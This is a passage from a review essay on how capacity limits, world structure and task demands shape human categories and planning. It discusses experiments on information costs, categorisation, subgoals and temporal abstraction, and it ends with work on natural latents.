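Economists have replied by changing the cost. Hébert and Woodford (2021), in *Neighborhood-Based Information Costs*, start from the observation that in many settings some states lie closer together than others. In the version that Dean and Neligh fitted, each pair of adjacent states forms a neighbourhood, and the agent pays

κ₁ I(W;A) + κ₂ Σ p(pair) I(W;A|pair)

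The first term is the usual penalty on the information rate, with κ₁ replacing 1/β. In the second term, I(W;A|pair) measures how much the action still depends on the state once we know which pair the state is in. An agent therefore incurs an additional penalty for behaving differently in two adjacent states.

With four equally likely states (49, 50, 51 and 52 red balls), one task might require the agent to separate the two lower numbers from the two higher ones, and another to separate odd from even. Perfect performance takes 1 bit in either task, so they are equally demanding by the ordinary measure. But the second task requires different actions in all three adjacent pairs, compared with only one in the first, so it is three times as demanding by the local measure.

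The effect on behaviour is large. With a reward of $10 and both prices at $5 per nat, close to the values Dean and Neligh estimated for their fourth experiment, the best policy in the low–high task is right 84 per cent of the time for 49 and 52, and 76 per cent for 50 and 51. Average accuracy is 80 per cent in this task and 70 per cent in the odd–even task.

Neighbourhood costs therefore change the predicted groups in two ways. States with the same payoff no longer get exactly the same policy, so groups blur near their boundaries. The agent also finds groups of similar states easier to use than equally valuable groups of scattered ones. Under a plain information cost, the limit determines only how finely the agent divides the states, but here its form also influences which states belong together. Capacity limits thus play a larger part in creating abstraction, but the modeller has to specify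 which states are neighbours as well as what each action is worth.

The new cost fits the boundary errors well. In the fourth experiment, it scored 313 on the Akaike criterion, which rewards fit and penalises extra parameters (lower is better), compared with 479 for plain mutual information. Some form of neighbourhood cost best described 73 per cent of the participants. But the new cost doesn't explain why people respond so weakly to rewards, because with only two states it reduces to mutual information. When Dean and Neligh fitted both experiments together, adding neighbourhoods alone gave a score of 1,675, barely better than the 1,681 for plain mutual information. Adding neighbourhoods and also replacing entropy with a more flexible measure of uncertainty lowered the score to 624.

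One can also defend neighbourhood costs as a description of how people gather information. In *Rational Inattention and Sequential Information Sampling*, Hébert and Woodford show that costs of this kind can arise when an agent gathers evidence gradually and decides when to stop. Dean and Neligh suggest, without settling the question, that people may instead have to learn each ball's colour separately. Someone who glances at a few balls learns little about whether 50 or 51 are red, whatever the payoffs.

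### Ellipses and three sizes of button

Dean and Neligh's participants had no coarse answers to choose from. Lindig-León, Gottwald and Braun (2019) included such answers in the experiment they report in *Analyzing Abstraction and Hierarchical Decision-Making in Absolute Identification by Information-Theoretic Bounded Rationality*. Eleven people, including the lead author, watched half-second clips of moving dots, some of which traced an ellipse. The ellipse had one of twelve shapes, from almost a vertical line to almost a circle.

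Participants answered by tapping one of 21 buttons in three rows. The 12 small buttons each covered one ellipse, and a correct tap earned 1 point. The 6 medium buttons each covered two neighbouring ellipses and earned 0.8, and the 3 large buttons each covered four and earned 0.6. Lindig-León and colleagues made the clips harder by adding random dots, and gave people either 5 seconds or 0.45 seconds to respond. A simple computer program could identify every ellipse, so the clips contained enough information and the difficulty lay in how people processed it.

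People moved to larger buttons as the task became harder, as the theory predicts. Everyone did the easier conditions first, so practice would have worked against this result. At a given information rate, they earned about 70 per cent of the best possible improvement over answering without any information. From one condition to the next, however, they gained 0.22 points per additional bit, almost exactly the 0.21 an optimal agent would have gained.

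The one-stage model also makes a more exact prediction: the choice between button sizes should not depend on the shape, because all twelve shapes have the same pattern of payoffs. But people used small buttons more often for shapes near the two ends of the scale, and when they chose the wrong button, it tended to be a neighbour of the right one. They also used all three sizes within a single condition, while the optimal agent uses at most two adjacent sizes.

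In the model's exact solution with these payoffs, an agent that faces a fixed penalty per bit of information should use the medium buttons, in the middle row, only when β is between about 3.05 and 3.28. Below that range it should use the large buttons, and above it the small ones. An agent with a cap on information would use the medium buttons over a much wider range, from roughly 0.5 to 1.7 bits of capacity, by mixing them with the large or small ones. People shifted gradually between rows, which looks more like the behaviour of an agent with a cap, or of one whose penalty varies from trial to trial.

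Lindig-León and colleagues compared several explanations for the missing 30 per cent by how well each predicted responses it had not been fitted to. A fixed default did badly because it couldn't account for the change in button size between conditions. Models in which people valued the points differently also did badly. The two models that best predicted which button people pressed assume that perception adds noise to the shape, making neighbouring shapes easy to confuse. Both were among the top three models for nine of the eleven participants.

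For the choice of row alone, a layered model did better. It has the same parallel arrangement as the medical example, with a first stage that selects a level of precision and a second that selects a button within that level. This is some evidence that people decide how precise to be separately from deciding what they saw. The three rows were already on the screen, so it isn't evidence that a limit made people build a hierarchy. When the model includes perceptual noise that makes some shapes harder to identify than others, it also makes sense for the first stage to depend on the shape.

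### Costly and harmless confusions

In *Efficient coding explains the universal law of generalization in human perception* (2018), Chris Sims, a cognitive scientist and not the economist of the same name, still uses mutual information to measure the processing required and accounts for similarity through the utilities. He set out to explain a regularity that the psychologist Roger Shepard described in 1987. The more different two stimuli seem, the less people and animals generalise from one to the other, and the decline follows an exponential curve.

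Let L(x,y) be the loss from perceiving stimulus x as y, with no loss for perceiving it correctly. The optimal policy then perceives x as y with probability p(y) exp(−βL(x,y)) / Z(x). Shepard measured generalisation by multiplying the probabilities of the two possible confusions, dividing by the probabilities of the two correct responses, and taking the square root. The defaults and the Z terms cancel, which leaves

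G = exp(−β [L(x,y) + L(y,x)] / 2)

Generalisation thus falls exponentially with the average loss from confusing the two stimuli. If the loss is proportional to how different they seem, this is Shepard's law. β sets the steepness of the curve. A tighter capacity limit flattens the curve, so an observer generalises more widely.

Sims fitted the theory to nine experiments in which people identified tastes, colours, musical timbres and other stimuli, and the theory reproduced their confusions almost perfectly. This is weak evidence on its own, because Sims inferred the losses from the same confusions. Two other tests are stricter. The first used recordings of spoken consonants with six levels of background noise. The theory predicts that more noise will lower the information rate and flatten the curve, and the slopes closely followed its predictions. In the second, on loudness, participants at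 first lost the same number of points for overestimates and underestimates. When overestimates lost them more points, the losses inferred from their confusions became asymmetric in the same way.

The loudness experiment supports the idea that utilities shape which stimuli people confuse. But an observer who follows an exponential curve responds slightly differently to every stimulus, so this version of efficient coding explains similarity without producing distinct groups.

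It also gives the theorist a lot of freedom. If people confuse two stimuli more than their pay would justify, the theorist can always say that they privately regard the mistake as minor. Lindig-León and colleagues tried this with the ellipses by adding a private reward for near misses. The model then explained why wrong answers clustered around the right one, but it predicted that people would switch to the smaller buttons earlier than they did, and their efficiency was still only about 70 per cent. In the ball experiment, a private reward for near misses would explain little, since each participant had only two actions and one was simply wrong.

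### Chairs, colours and the categories of language models

Outside the laboratory, people aren't told the payoffs, and their categories have names. Shown a picture of a kitchen chair, most people say "chair" rather than "furniture" or "kitchen chair". In 1976, Eleanor Rosch and her colleagues called categories like "chair" the basic level. They found that people could list few features shared by all furniture, many shared by all chairs, and hardly any more shared by all kitchen chairs.

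In 1992 James Corter and Mark Gluck explained the preference by how well a category helps people predict features. Their score for a category c is

P(c) Σ [P(f|c)² − P(f)²]

where the sum runs over the possible values of each feature. The squares give the chance of guessing a feature correctly if one guesses each value as often as it occurs. They also proposed a version that measures the reduction in uncertainty about the features.

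Suppose eight equally common kinds of object form four middle-sized categories and two broad ones. Each broad category has one feature of its own, each middle-sized category has six, and each narrow kind has one, making 34 features in all. The table gives the average number of additional features that someone would guess correctly after learning an object's category.

| Categories | Extra correct guesses | Corter and Gluck's score per category | Extra correct guesses minus 3 per bit |
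|---|---|---|---|
| Two broad | 4.25 | 2.1 | 1.25 |
| Four middle-sized | 10.75 | 2.7 | 4.75 |
| Eight narrow | 11.75 | 1.5 | 2.75 |

The narrow categories always predict the most, so the preference for the middle ones must come from a penalty for having more categories. In Corter and Gluck's score, the factor P(c) lowers the score of rare categories. A penalty on information has the same effect. Among these ready-made groupings, the middle one is best for any penalty between 1 and about 5.4 correct guesses per bit, and the broad one is never best. "Chair" is therefore a good compression for predicting features under either kind of limit, so we can't infer from the basic level which kind people have.

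The example also shows that the preferred level can change while capacity stays the same. If someone learns to recognise six features of each narrow kind instead of one, the narrow categories become the best choice at a penalty of 3 per bit. James Tanaka and Marjorie Taylor reported in 1991 that dog and bird experts often used narrower names within their own field. The experts need not have had better memory or attention than other people, because knowing more about a category's members makes finer distinctions more useful.

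Colour words allow a more quantitative test. In 2018, Noga Zaslavsky and her colleagues used the information bottleneck to analyse colour naming in English and 110 other languages. In their model, a speaker picks a word for a colour, and a listener tries to recover the colour from the word. A vocabulary is complex if the word depends strongly on the colour, and accurate if the listener's guess is close. Each level of complexity has a maximum possible accuracy, and the languages came close to it. As the model's limit on complexity loosened, new colour categories appeared in an order that resembled the way colour vocabularies are thought to grow.

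This is the best evidence here that human categories are close to optimal compressions, and it covers many languages with a single trade-off. But Zaslavsky and her colleagues built colour similarity into the problem by representing each intended colour as a blurred region in a space of perceived colours. A listener who recovers a neighbouring shade is then nearly right, which favours compact categories. The limit also applies to a shared vocabulary rather than to one person's ability to tell colours apart, and people can see many more differences than they have common words for.

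In 2025, Chen Shani and her colleagues compared human categories with those of language models and reached what looks like the opposite conclusion. They grouped the models' internal vectors for about a thousand words from classic studies of categorisation, including Rosch's. The groups broadly matched human ones such as birds and furniture, but the models were poor at capturing how typical an item is of its category, such as that a robin is a more typical bird than a penguin. They also scored each set of categories by the information it retains plus the spread of the vectors within each category. By this measure, the models' categories were more efficient than the human ones.

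The comparison favours the models because the clustering method chooses groups that keep this same spread small. People need categories for other purposes, such as predicting what an animal will do or deciding what to eat, and two things can be alike for those purposes even if their word vectors are far apart. Human categories may therefore be efficient for the people who use them despite scoring poorly on this measure.

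The colour study and the language-model study differ mainly in the purpose they assign to categories. Human categories compress information well when the aim is to predict features or to convey roughly the right colour, and in both cases similar things already share much of what has to be preserved. The ball experiment is a harder test because the experimenters fixed the utilities in advance, and there people fell short of the grouping that a penalty on mutual information prescribes. A penalty that is larger for fine perceptual distinctions describes their choices better, but it is not yet known whether it would also predict where people draw the line between a chair and a stool.

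## Human planning with simplified maps and subgoals

In the experiments with balls and ellipses, people had trouble telling situations apart. Someone planning a route, by contrast, often has a map that shows everything she needs but still has to work out which turns to take. A penalty on the information she uses at each step measures the effort of following a policy, but not the effort of finding one. Psychologists who study planning therefore usually penalise either the number of details a planner keeps in mind or the running time of her search for a plan.

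### Which obstacles people keep in mind

Ho, Abel and colleagues (2021), in *People construct simplified mental representations to plan*, modelled a limit on details. Their planner picks a subset c of the cause-and-effect relationships in a task, such as "walking into this sofa stops you", and plans as if nothing else were true. It then has to carry out the plan in the real task. The value of the subset is

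V(c) = U(π_c) − |c|

where π_c is the best plan for the simplified task, U(π_c) is what that plan earns in the real one, and |c| is the number of relationships in the subset.

In their experiments, the task was to cross a maze, each relationship was an obstacle, and each step reduced utility by 1. An obstacle therefore belongs in the subset only if ignoring it would waste more than one step on average. Ignoring some obstacles wastes far more, because the model never revises its plan on the way. If the plan runs into an ignored obstacle, the model can stay stuck there and lose nearly 100 steps. The exact size of the penalty then hardly affects whether the obstacle belongs in the subset.

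Leaving out an obstacle is a form of state abstraction, if the layout of the maze counts as part of the world state. A planner who ignores three of the seven obstacles would make the same plan whether or not each of the three was there, so she treats at least eight mazes as one. The groups have sharp boundaries because the model either includes an obstacle or leaves it out.

In the first experiment, 161 people each crossed twelve mazes on an 11 × 11 grid and then rated how aware they had been of each obstacle. The model's division of the 84 obstacles into relevant and irrelevant matched people's ratings fairly well (an effect size w of 0.52, where 0.5 counts as large). The model also predicted awareness when the obstacles disappeared after the first step, which forced people to plan in advance, and when people answered the questions before walking the route.

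People might remember obstacles just because they walk past them, so Ho and colleagues designed four mazes in which some obstacles affected the choice of route but lay far from the best one. After each maze, 78 people saw two obstacles and had to pick the one that had been in the maze. The odds of a correct answer nearly doubled with each increase of one standard deviation in the model's prediction.

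Two control groups saw the same mazes without having to plan. One group watched for a red dot, and the other followed markers along somebody else's route. After Ho and colleagues took the control groups' memories into account, an increase of one standard deviation in the model's prediction still multiplied the odds of a correct answer by about 1.8. In another version, people had to move the mouse over an obstacle to see it, and they were more likely to look at obstacles the model included.

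The analysis tested the model alongside ten other predictors, including distance from the route and measures of which obstacles a search would run into. In the first experiment, distance from the route was a better predictor than the model. Removing distance worsened the Akaike score by 1,080 points, while removing the model worsened it by 499. In the awareness ratings for the four special mazes, the model was the better predictor. Removing it worsened the score by 484 points, compared with 72 for distance.

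This is good evidence that people plan with a reduced description and that usefulness largely determines what it includes. It is weaker evidence that a capacity limit is the cause, since nobody varied capacity, and an unlimited planner could also ignore the irrelevant obstacles at no loss. The model also doesn't explain how people find the right subset of obstacles. Ho and colleagues computed it by planning with all 128 combinations of seven obstacles, which takes far more computation than solving the complete maze once. They present the result as a standard for comparison, not a description of what people do.

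*Estimating cognitive biases with attention-aware inverse planning* (2025) extends the same calculation from mazes to driving, where someone about to overtake needs to consider the cars in the passing lane as well as the car in front.

### Obstacles next to important ones

The obstacles people include in their mental maps depend partly on location, whereas the ideal planner selects obstacles only by their effect on the plan. In *How attention simplifies mental representations for planning*, da Silva Castanheira, He and colleagues (2026) reanalysed two of the earlier datasets and tested another 35 people in a laboratory. People who were aware of an obstacle also tended to be aware of its two nearest neighbours and less aware of the obstacles farthest away, even after the researchers controlled for each obstacle's relevance. Irrelevant obstacles thus entered people's maps because they were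 near relevant ones.

In the laboratory, people had six seconds to plan while keeping their eyes on the centre of the screen. Their awareness of the obstacles came closer to the ideal when the relevant ones were all on the left or all on the right. An eye tracker confirmed that they mostly kept their eyes still, so the effect comes from attention rather than where they looked.

da Silva Castanheira and colleagues corrected the model by averaging each obstacle's predicted relevance with the mean relevance of its neighbours within three squares. An irrelevant obstacle beside two essential ones rises from 0 to 0.5, and an essential obstacle among irrelevant ones falls from 1 to 0.5. The correction improved the fit in all three datasets, by 85, 203 and 71 points on the Bayesian information criterion. In the laboratory data, all of the improvement came from mazes with relevant obstacles on both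 sides. Where they lay on one side, the original model fitted better by 42 points. As in Dean and Neligh's ball-counting experiment, utilities alone don't fully predict how people simplify.

People also crossed mazes faster on trials where their awareness departed further from the ideal subset, which is hard to reconcile with the idea that they aim for it. The researchers suggest that the arrangement of the obstacles may have affected both speed and awareness. Alternatively, it may be wrong to penalise the number of obstacles, since taking in a whole cluster may require less effort than picking one obstacle out of it.

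### Subgoals that shorten the search

A planner can also keep the whole map and divide the journey into stages. Someone who wants to walk from work to the post office might first plan a route to a café she knows, and then one from there to the post office. In *Humans decompose tasks by trading off utility and computational cost*, Correa, Ho and colleagues (2023) asked which subgoals, such as the café, a planner should choose if she also wants to limit the time she spends searching.

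Their theory nests three optimisations. In the innermost one, a search algorithm finds a path from the current state w to a subgoal z. Its payoff is

R(w,z) = −(average path length + average search time)

In the middle one, the planner picks the best sequence of subgoals for reaching her goal g:

V(w,g) = max over z of [R(w,z) + V(z,g)]

Here z can be any subgoal in the available set Z or the goal itself, and V(g,g) is zero. In the outermost one, she chooses the set Z that gives the highest average over all the journeys she may have to make:

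V(Z) = Σ p(w,g) V(w,g)

The planner has to use the same set of subgoals for every journey, just as one default had to serve every state in Genewein and Braun's model. A friend's house on the far side of town is a poor subgoal because it helps only with visits to that friend. The planner has a single layer of subgoals above her individual steps, so the three optimisations are not three levels of abstraction. She can use subgoals without grouping states.

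Whether a subgoal helps depends on how the planner searches. Breadth-first search examines every place one step away, then every place two steps away, and so on. On an open grid, the number of places within reach grows quickly with distance, so two short searches examine fewer places than one long one. *Resource-rational Task Decomposition to Minimize Planning Costs* (Correa, Ho and colleagues, 2020) gives an example in which a subgoal reduces the number of places examined from 49 to 26.

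Iterative deepening follows one route at a time up to a depth limit, backs up to try the others, and starts again with a higher limit if it hasn't found the goal. It examines the same places repeatedly but stores only the current route, whereas breadth-first search stores every place it has visited. A random walk stores nothing and moves to a neighbouring place at random.

Correa and colleagues found that, on a grid, a subgoal halfway to the goal made breadth-first search and iterative deepening faster but made the random walk slower. A random walk may reach the goal without passing through the subgoal, and those arrivals don't count if it has to reach the subgoal first.

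The shape of the map also matters. Suppose eight places lie on a ring road and the goal is directly opposite the start. The table gives the average number of places each search examines, or the number of moves for the random walk.

| Search method | Straight to the goal | Through a subgoal halfway there |
|---|---|---|
| Iterative deepening | 20 | 14 |
| Breadth-first search | 8 | 9 |
| Random walk | 16 | 24 |

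On the ring, the subgoal helps iterative deepening but hinders the other two planners. Iterative deepening benefits because it restarts fewer times when the target is nearer. Breadth-first search gains nothing because the road never branches, so the number of locations to check at each step doesn't grow with distance.

This result qualifies the claim that limited minds need hierarchy. A planner with little time but plenty of memory could use breadth-first search and might have little use for subgoals. A planner with little memory might have to use iterative deepening, and then subgoals would save a lot of time. A planner who can remember nothing and wanders at random should avoid subgoals. Correa and colleagues penalise only time and path length, and leave a penalty on memory to later work.

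### Regions worth a routine

In an older account, subgoals are useful because an agent can reuse the routes to them. In *Optimal Behavioral Hierarchy*, Solway, Diuk and colleagues (2014) divide a map into regions and give the agent a stored routine for reaching each exit. They measure how many bits it takes to specify the best route for every possible journey.

Suppose 20 journeys share a stretch of three steps, with three possible directions at each step. Specifying the stretch separately for every journey takes 20 × 3 × log₂ 3, or about 95 bits. Storing it once as a routine takes about 5 bits. The agent then has four options instead of three at the start of the stretch, so calling the routine takes 2 bits per journey, and the total falls to about 45 bits. But each extra routine lengthens the list of options, so a routine that few journeys can use makes the description longer.

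The division with the shortest description also minimises the geometric mean of the number of attempts an agent needs to find the right behaviour by trial and error. In a world of four rooms, an agent with routines for reaching the doorways learned faster than one without routines, and an agent with routines for reaching the corners learned slowest. The description length, in bits, measures how much the agent has to store for all its journeys together, which is different from the information rate.

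In the first of four small experiments by Solway and colleagues, 40 people learned which places in a town of ten were neighbours, without seeing a map. Each place had three neighbours, but a single link joined the two halves of the town. People then chose where to put a bus stop they could ride to from anywhere. They chose the two places at the ends of that link 4.4 times as often as the others, after adjustment for chance.

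The bus stop is poor evidence about the role of capacity limits, because it saves steps even for a traveller who can plan any route instantly. The 2020 study by Correa and colleagues also found that under breadth-first search, no subgoal in this town does better than planning without one, so search time can't explain the choice of subgoal in that case.

The other three experiments test planning more directly. Ten people who had to name places along a shortest route tended to name the bottleneck first. Another 21 people had to judge whether a place lay on the route, and they were quicker when that place was the bottleneck.

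The last 35 people solved the Tower of Hanoi, a puzzle about moving disks between pegs. One problem has two equally short solutions, one crossing a single boundary between regions and the other crossing two. Seventeen people mostly took the solution with one crossing, and seven mostly took the one with two. This preference suggests that people planned in terms of regions.

*Discovery of hierarchical representations for efficient planning* (Tomov, Yagati and colleagues, 2020) treats the grouping of states as an inference about how the world is organised. Its model sorts states into clusters with many links inside them and few between them, and the states in each cluster have similar rewards. Because the model counts links, it can miss a place that every route between two areas passes through. For example, if two halves of a town meet only at a square with many streets, fewer links may cross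 somewhere else, and the model then draws the boundary there.

### Where 806 people put their subgoals

Most of the maps in earlier experiments had an obvious bottleneck, which is the best subgoal under all these accounts. To distinguish the accounts, Correa and colleagues computed each one's best subgoals on all 11,117 ways of linking eight places into a connected map. The best subgoals for iterative deepening closely matched betweenness centrality, a simple measure of how often a place lies on the shortest paths between other places. For a random walk, the best subgoals tended to be the places with the most neighbours.

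They then tested people on 30 maps, drawn at random from the 1,676 that suited the experiment. Of the 952 people who finished, 806 navigated well enough to be included in the analysis. The places appeared as icons in a random order around a circle, so distances on the screen were uninformative. While travelling, people saw only the links from their current place, but they could study the whole map between journeys.

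Afterwards they answered three kinds of question. For each of ten journeys, they named a place they would visit on the way and the subgoal they would set, if any. Finally, they chose one place they would like to be able to teleport to. For each account, the table gives a likelihood-ratio statistic, which measures how much better the account predicts the answers than random choice does.

| Account | Subgoal | Place on the way | Teleport |
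|---|---|---|---|
| Betweenness centrality | 5,598 | 4,666 | 307 |
| Search time, iterative deepening | 5,183 | 3,941 | 156 |
| Search time, breadth-first | 4,413 | 3,403 | 55 |
| Solway and colleagues | 3,930 | 3,073 | 114 |
| Tomov and colleagues | 3,679 | 3,056 | 102 |
| How often the person had visited each place | 3,223 | 2,673 | 103 |
| Search time, random walk | 687 | 1,822 | 40 |

Search time with iterative deepening predicted the answers best among the accounts of what an ideal planner would do. The comparison slightly disadvantages Solway's and Tomov's accounts, because they divide a map into regions and Correa and colleagues had to decide how to turn the boundaries into subgoals.

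Betweenness centrality did even better, although its definition doesn't involve search. Correa and colleagues suggest that people use something like it as a shortcut to find the subgoals that would save the most planning. This is possible, but a place's centrality doesn't depend on the traveller's capacity limits. People's answers could reflect a sense of which places lie between others rather than how much effort planning takes.

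The shortcut also takes a lot of computation, because calculating centrality exactly requires finding the shortest paths between all pairs of places. People could instead estimate centrality by noticing which places they pass through most often. To test this, the researchers added short journeys to the less visited places, which weakened the link between centrality and number of visits. The number of visits then predicted the answers less well than centrality did, so how people find central places remains unexplained.

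The subgoals people named were only modestly related to the routes they took. When a journey had several shortest routes, 75 per cent of the time people took one that passed through the subgoal they later named. Choosing among those routes at random would have given 71 per cent. People who named subgoals more often also took shorter paths overall (r = −0.29). The instructions told everyone that subgoals might be helpful, so the experiment is evidence about which subgoals people choose, not about whether limited capacity leads them to use subgoals.

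### Summaries of what usually comes next

Planners can also simplify by skipping steps in time. Someone deciding which of two restaurants to visit could go through both menus and compare the best dishes, or she could recall what she usually orders at each and compare those. The second method is quicker, but it misleads her if one of her usual dishes has got worse.

Kahn and Daw (2025), in *Humans rationally balance detailed and temporally abstract world models*, designed a game around this difference. One hundred people repeatedly chose one of two islands and then one of the two boats there. Each boat held treasure with some hidden probability. Between trips, a random boat visited them at home, so they learned about that boat without choosing an island. A detailed planner then values each island by its better boat, while a planner who uses a summary values it by the boats she has usually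 picked there.

Every 16 to 24 trials the probabilities changed, in one of two main ways. The table shows an example of each.

| | Island A, boats 1 and 2 | Island B, boats 1 and 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Before | 0.15, 0.85 | 0.325, 0.675 |
| Change that suits the summary | 0.325, 0.675 | 0.15, 0.85 |
| Change that upsets it | 0.675, 0.325 | 0.85, 0.15 |

Before the change, boat 2 is the better boat on both islands. After the first kind of change it still is, so a person who expects to take boat 2 is right to prefer island B. After the second kind, still expecting to take boat 2, she expects 0.325 from island A and 0.15 from island B, so she chooses A even though the best boat is now at B.

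People combined the summary with detailed planning. The summary had a weight of 0.60 after changes that suited it and 0.34 after changes that disrupted it, with detailed planning making up the rest. The summary's estimated weight was higher after the changes that suited it for 93 of the 100 people. Their capacity presumably stayed the same, so the difference reflects how far they could rely on the summary.

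Kahn and Daw also fitted a model in which a single parameter covers the whole range between the two methods. For this game, its value for an island comes to

(1/β) ln Σ p₀(boat) exp(β × value of the boat)

This is the same expression as the value of the best policy for Genewein and Braun's limited agent, with the person's own habits as the default. Suppose she has taken boat 2 on 90 per cent of her visits when the upsetting change occurs. At β = 1, island A is worth 0.37 and island B 0.25, so she mistakenly chooses A. At β = 10, they are worth 0.47 and 0.62, so she correctly chooses B. A high β requires larger and more precise numbers, which Kahn and Daw interpret as requiring more bits. A tighter limit can therefore lead a planner to use a more abstract model of the future, one that averages over what she will do next without merging the two islands or any of the boats.

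### Thinking less when the future is uncertain

Planning is less useful when chance is likely to upset the plan. In *Environmental stochasticity reduces human planning effort*, Lei, Olieslagers and colleagues (2026) had people choose paths down a branching tree of treasure chests labelled with 1 to 9 points. They ran three experiments, each with 100 people and a different kind of chance. In one, some labels could be meaningless. In another, the chests farther down could change value after every step. In the third, people who chose left could be sent right.

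In all three experiments, people thought for less time before their first move when chance played a larger part. The fitted thinking time fell from no randomness to the highest level by about 47 per cent in the experiment with meaningless labels and by nearly 40 per cent in the other two.

The researchers then compared models of people's choices. The best models kept the planning horizon fixed and lowered β as randomness increased, so that choices depended less on the difference between the two branches. They fitted better than a model in which people responded to chance by looking fewer steps ahead. The best models also added up the labels in the tree without adjusting for chance. People thus used the same simplified model of the world at every level of randomness, rather than switching to a coarser one as planning became less worthwhile.

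Lei and colleagues interpret the falling β as policy compression. The choices alone don't fully support this interpretation, because a lean towards a default action distinguishes compression from noise, and their models have no default action.

In the experiment with meaningless labels, part of the fall in β would also appear in a planner without any limit. If three-quarters of the labels mean nothing, a difference of 4 points between two labels is worth only 1 point on average. If a planner gives the difference exactly that weight, a model that treats every label as accurate will estimate her β at a quarter of its original value. This can't be the whole explanation, because people still favoured higher labels when every label was meaningless. The shorter thinking times are better evidence of a trade-off between effort and reward, since a planner for whom thinking took no effort would have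 no reason to think for less time while some labels were still informative.

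## Other causes of hierarchical representations

Several of the findings so far fit other explanations about as well as they fit a capacity limit. For instance, people put subgoals at central places, but which places are central doesn't depend on the traveller's limits. *A Rational Account of Categorization Based on Information Theory* (2026) starts from the view that deriving people's categories requires assumptions about the objective of learning, the structure of the environment and the constraints on the learner. The capacity thesis mainly emphasizes one constraint, a limit on how closely actions can depend on the state. Other explanations emphasize the environment, the number of tasks, or resources that have little to do with that limit.

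### Structure in the world

Even someone with an excellent memory can have reason to group states when some parts of a system interact much more strongly than others. Suppose a building has two rooms, each divided into two cubicles, and heat passes a hundred times more easily between cubicles in the same room than between rooms. At a suitable rate of flow, temperature differences within a room halve every 21 minutes, while differences between rooms halve every 17 hours. After three hours, 0.2 per cent of the difference within a room remains, compared with 89 per cent of the difference between rooms. Someone forecasting tomorrow's temperatures therefore needs only each room's average temperature, which is two numbers instead of four.

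In *The Architecture of Complexity*, Simon (1962) used heat flow in a building to illustrate what he called near-decomposability. In such a system, the links within each part are stronger than the links between parts. Each part behaves almost independently in the short run, and in the long run it depends on the others only in aggregate.

*The Architecture of Complexity* also gives the example of a safe with ten dials, each with 100 settings. A burglar who tries whole combinations needs about 5 × 10¹⁹ attempts on average. If the safe is faulty and each dial clicks at its correct setting, she needs about 500. Her memory and patience are the same in both cases, so the difference comes entirely from the safe.

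But a forecaster with spare capacity could keep all four temperatures without losing anything. Near-decomposability determines which distinctions an agent can safely drop, but it doesn't give the agent a reason to drop them.

It is also unclear how much of the world is like this. Paul Cilliers, who wrote an introduction to a reprint of Simon's paper, finds the assumption "a little optimistic", because connections that cut across the hierarchy are nonlinear and hard to predict. *Simon on complexity* (2013) raises a similar problem with chaotic systems, where small initial differences can lead to large ones later. If the building behaved this way, differences between cubicles would matter again by the next day. Simon suspected that we might largely fail to observe or understand complex systems that lack a hierarchical structure. If so, the world looks more hierarchical to limited observers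 than it is, and part of the evidence that the world is hierarchical comes from their capacity limits.

Wentworth and Lorell (2025), in *Natural Latents*, give a more exact account of which summaries the world favours. A latent is a variable that a model uses to explain its observations without observing it directly. It is natural for two parts of the world if it meets two conditions:

- **Mediation:** given the latent, neither part provides any further information about the other.
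- **Redundancy:** one can work out the latent from either part alone.

The temperature of a gas approximately meets both conditions. We can estimate it from any small region and get nearly the same value. Once we know it, we learn almost nothing about the molecules in one region by observing those in a distant one.

Suppose Bob has a latent that mediates between two parts of the world, and Alice has one that she can work out from either part. Bob's latent captures all the information the two parts share, so it determines Alice's. A natural latent has both properties. If one exists, every complete explanation of how the parts are related contains it, and two people who have both found it can translate between their versions. Wentworth and Lorell also prove that only natural latents have this guarantee.

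None of this requires limited capacity, although Wentworth and Lorell suggest, less formally, that a predictor with limited bandwidth will tend to use natural latents because they are the smallest mediators. Their second reason for using natural latents applies even without that limit: a system that has to cope with faults in individual inputs should track whatever it can recover from any one of them.

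A small amount of noise can break these conditions, though. *two classical answers to what do two variables share* (2026) considers two copies of a fair coin toss. If the copies always match, the result of the toss is a natural latent containing 1 bit of information. If there is a 1 per cent chance that a fresh toss replaces one copy, the two still share 0.955 bits, but no informative variable can be determined with certainty from each copy alone.

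*Approximate natural latents have exact prices* (2026) derives the minimum error of an approximate natural latent for two normally distributed views of the same thing. With a correlation of 0.9, the views share 1.2 bits. If a latent explains all of their agreement, each view on average still adds at least 0.46 bits about the latent to what the other provides. If the observers tolerate some unexplained agreement, the best balance leaves 0.18 bits of agreement unexplained, and each view adds 0.18 bits on average. Errors of this size are large for a concept that carries only 1.2 bits, though they would hardly matter for one that carries hundreds.

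A more serious problem arises when two agents' models differ slightly. *Natural Latents Are Not Robust To Tiny Mixtures* (2024) describes one agent who is almost certain that a channel copies a million-bit message perfectly, and another who is almost certain that the output is unrelated to the input. Each gives the other's view a probability of 2⁻⁵⁰. About 50 bits of evidence would persuade either agent of the other's view, yet the first agent's natural latent is the million-bit message and the second's is empty.

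It is also unclear when natural latents provide sharp groups. A deterministic latent sorts states into groups, whereas a random one resembles the blurred policies described earlier. Wentworth and Lorell announced a proof that if an approximate random natural latent exists, a deterministic one does too, but they reported a fatal flaw in the proof in an update to the online version of *Natural Latents*. The general question was still open in July 2026. Natural latents also need not be compact. After Chan, Lang and Jenner objected in *Natural Abstractions* that several key claims lacked theoretical support, Wentworth conceded in *Brief responses to the critiques* that he had been wrong to assume they would be low-dimensional.

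*Abstractions are not Natural* raises the objection that the way states are grouped depends on the agent as much as on the world. It describes a game on a 6 × 6 grid of pixels, in which a player earns points for making the top half black and the bottom half white. A program could list the right action for each of the 36 pixels, or it could use the groups "top half" and "bottom half". A penalty on long programs favours the groups. If the points depend instead on the outer rim and the inner square, the same penalty favours those two regions as the groups.

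A defender of natural abstractions replied that a narrow agent may use only some of them, while a very capable agent with general abilities needs nearly all of them, because reasoning that is correct and uses few resources relies on them. Both sides give limited resources some role, but the resource isn't the information rate. The long program and the short one flip the same pixels at the same moments, so I(W;A) is the same for both.

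To separate the effects of world structure from those of a capacity limit, an experimenter could change the world's structure while keeping the agent the same, then loosen the agent's limit while keeping the world the same. In the shop without bestsellers, states had nothing in common and formed no intermediate groups, however heavily information use was penalized. This suggests that removing shared structure from the world would also remove the intermediate groups. The second change is more revealing, because an agent that infers clusters from the links on a map, as in the model by Tomov and colleagues, should keep using them however much capacity it gains.

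### Too few examples

Suppose a gardener wants to predict the height of her tomato plants. She grows eight varieties in two families, each with two groups of two varieties. The families differ by 8 cm on average, the groups within a family by 4 cm, and the varieties within a group by 2 cm. Heights within a variety have a standard deviation of 10 cm. She has measured m plants of each variety, and she predicts each new plant's height from the average of its category.

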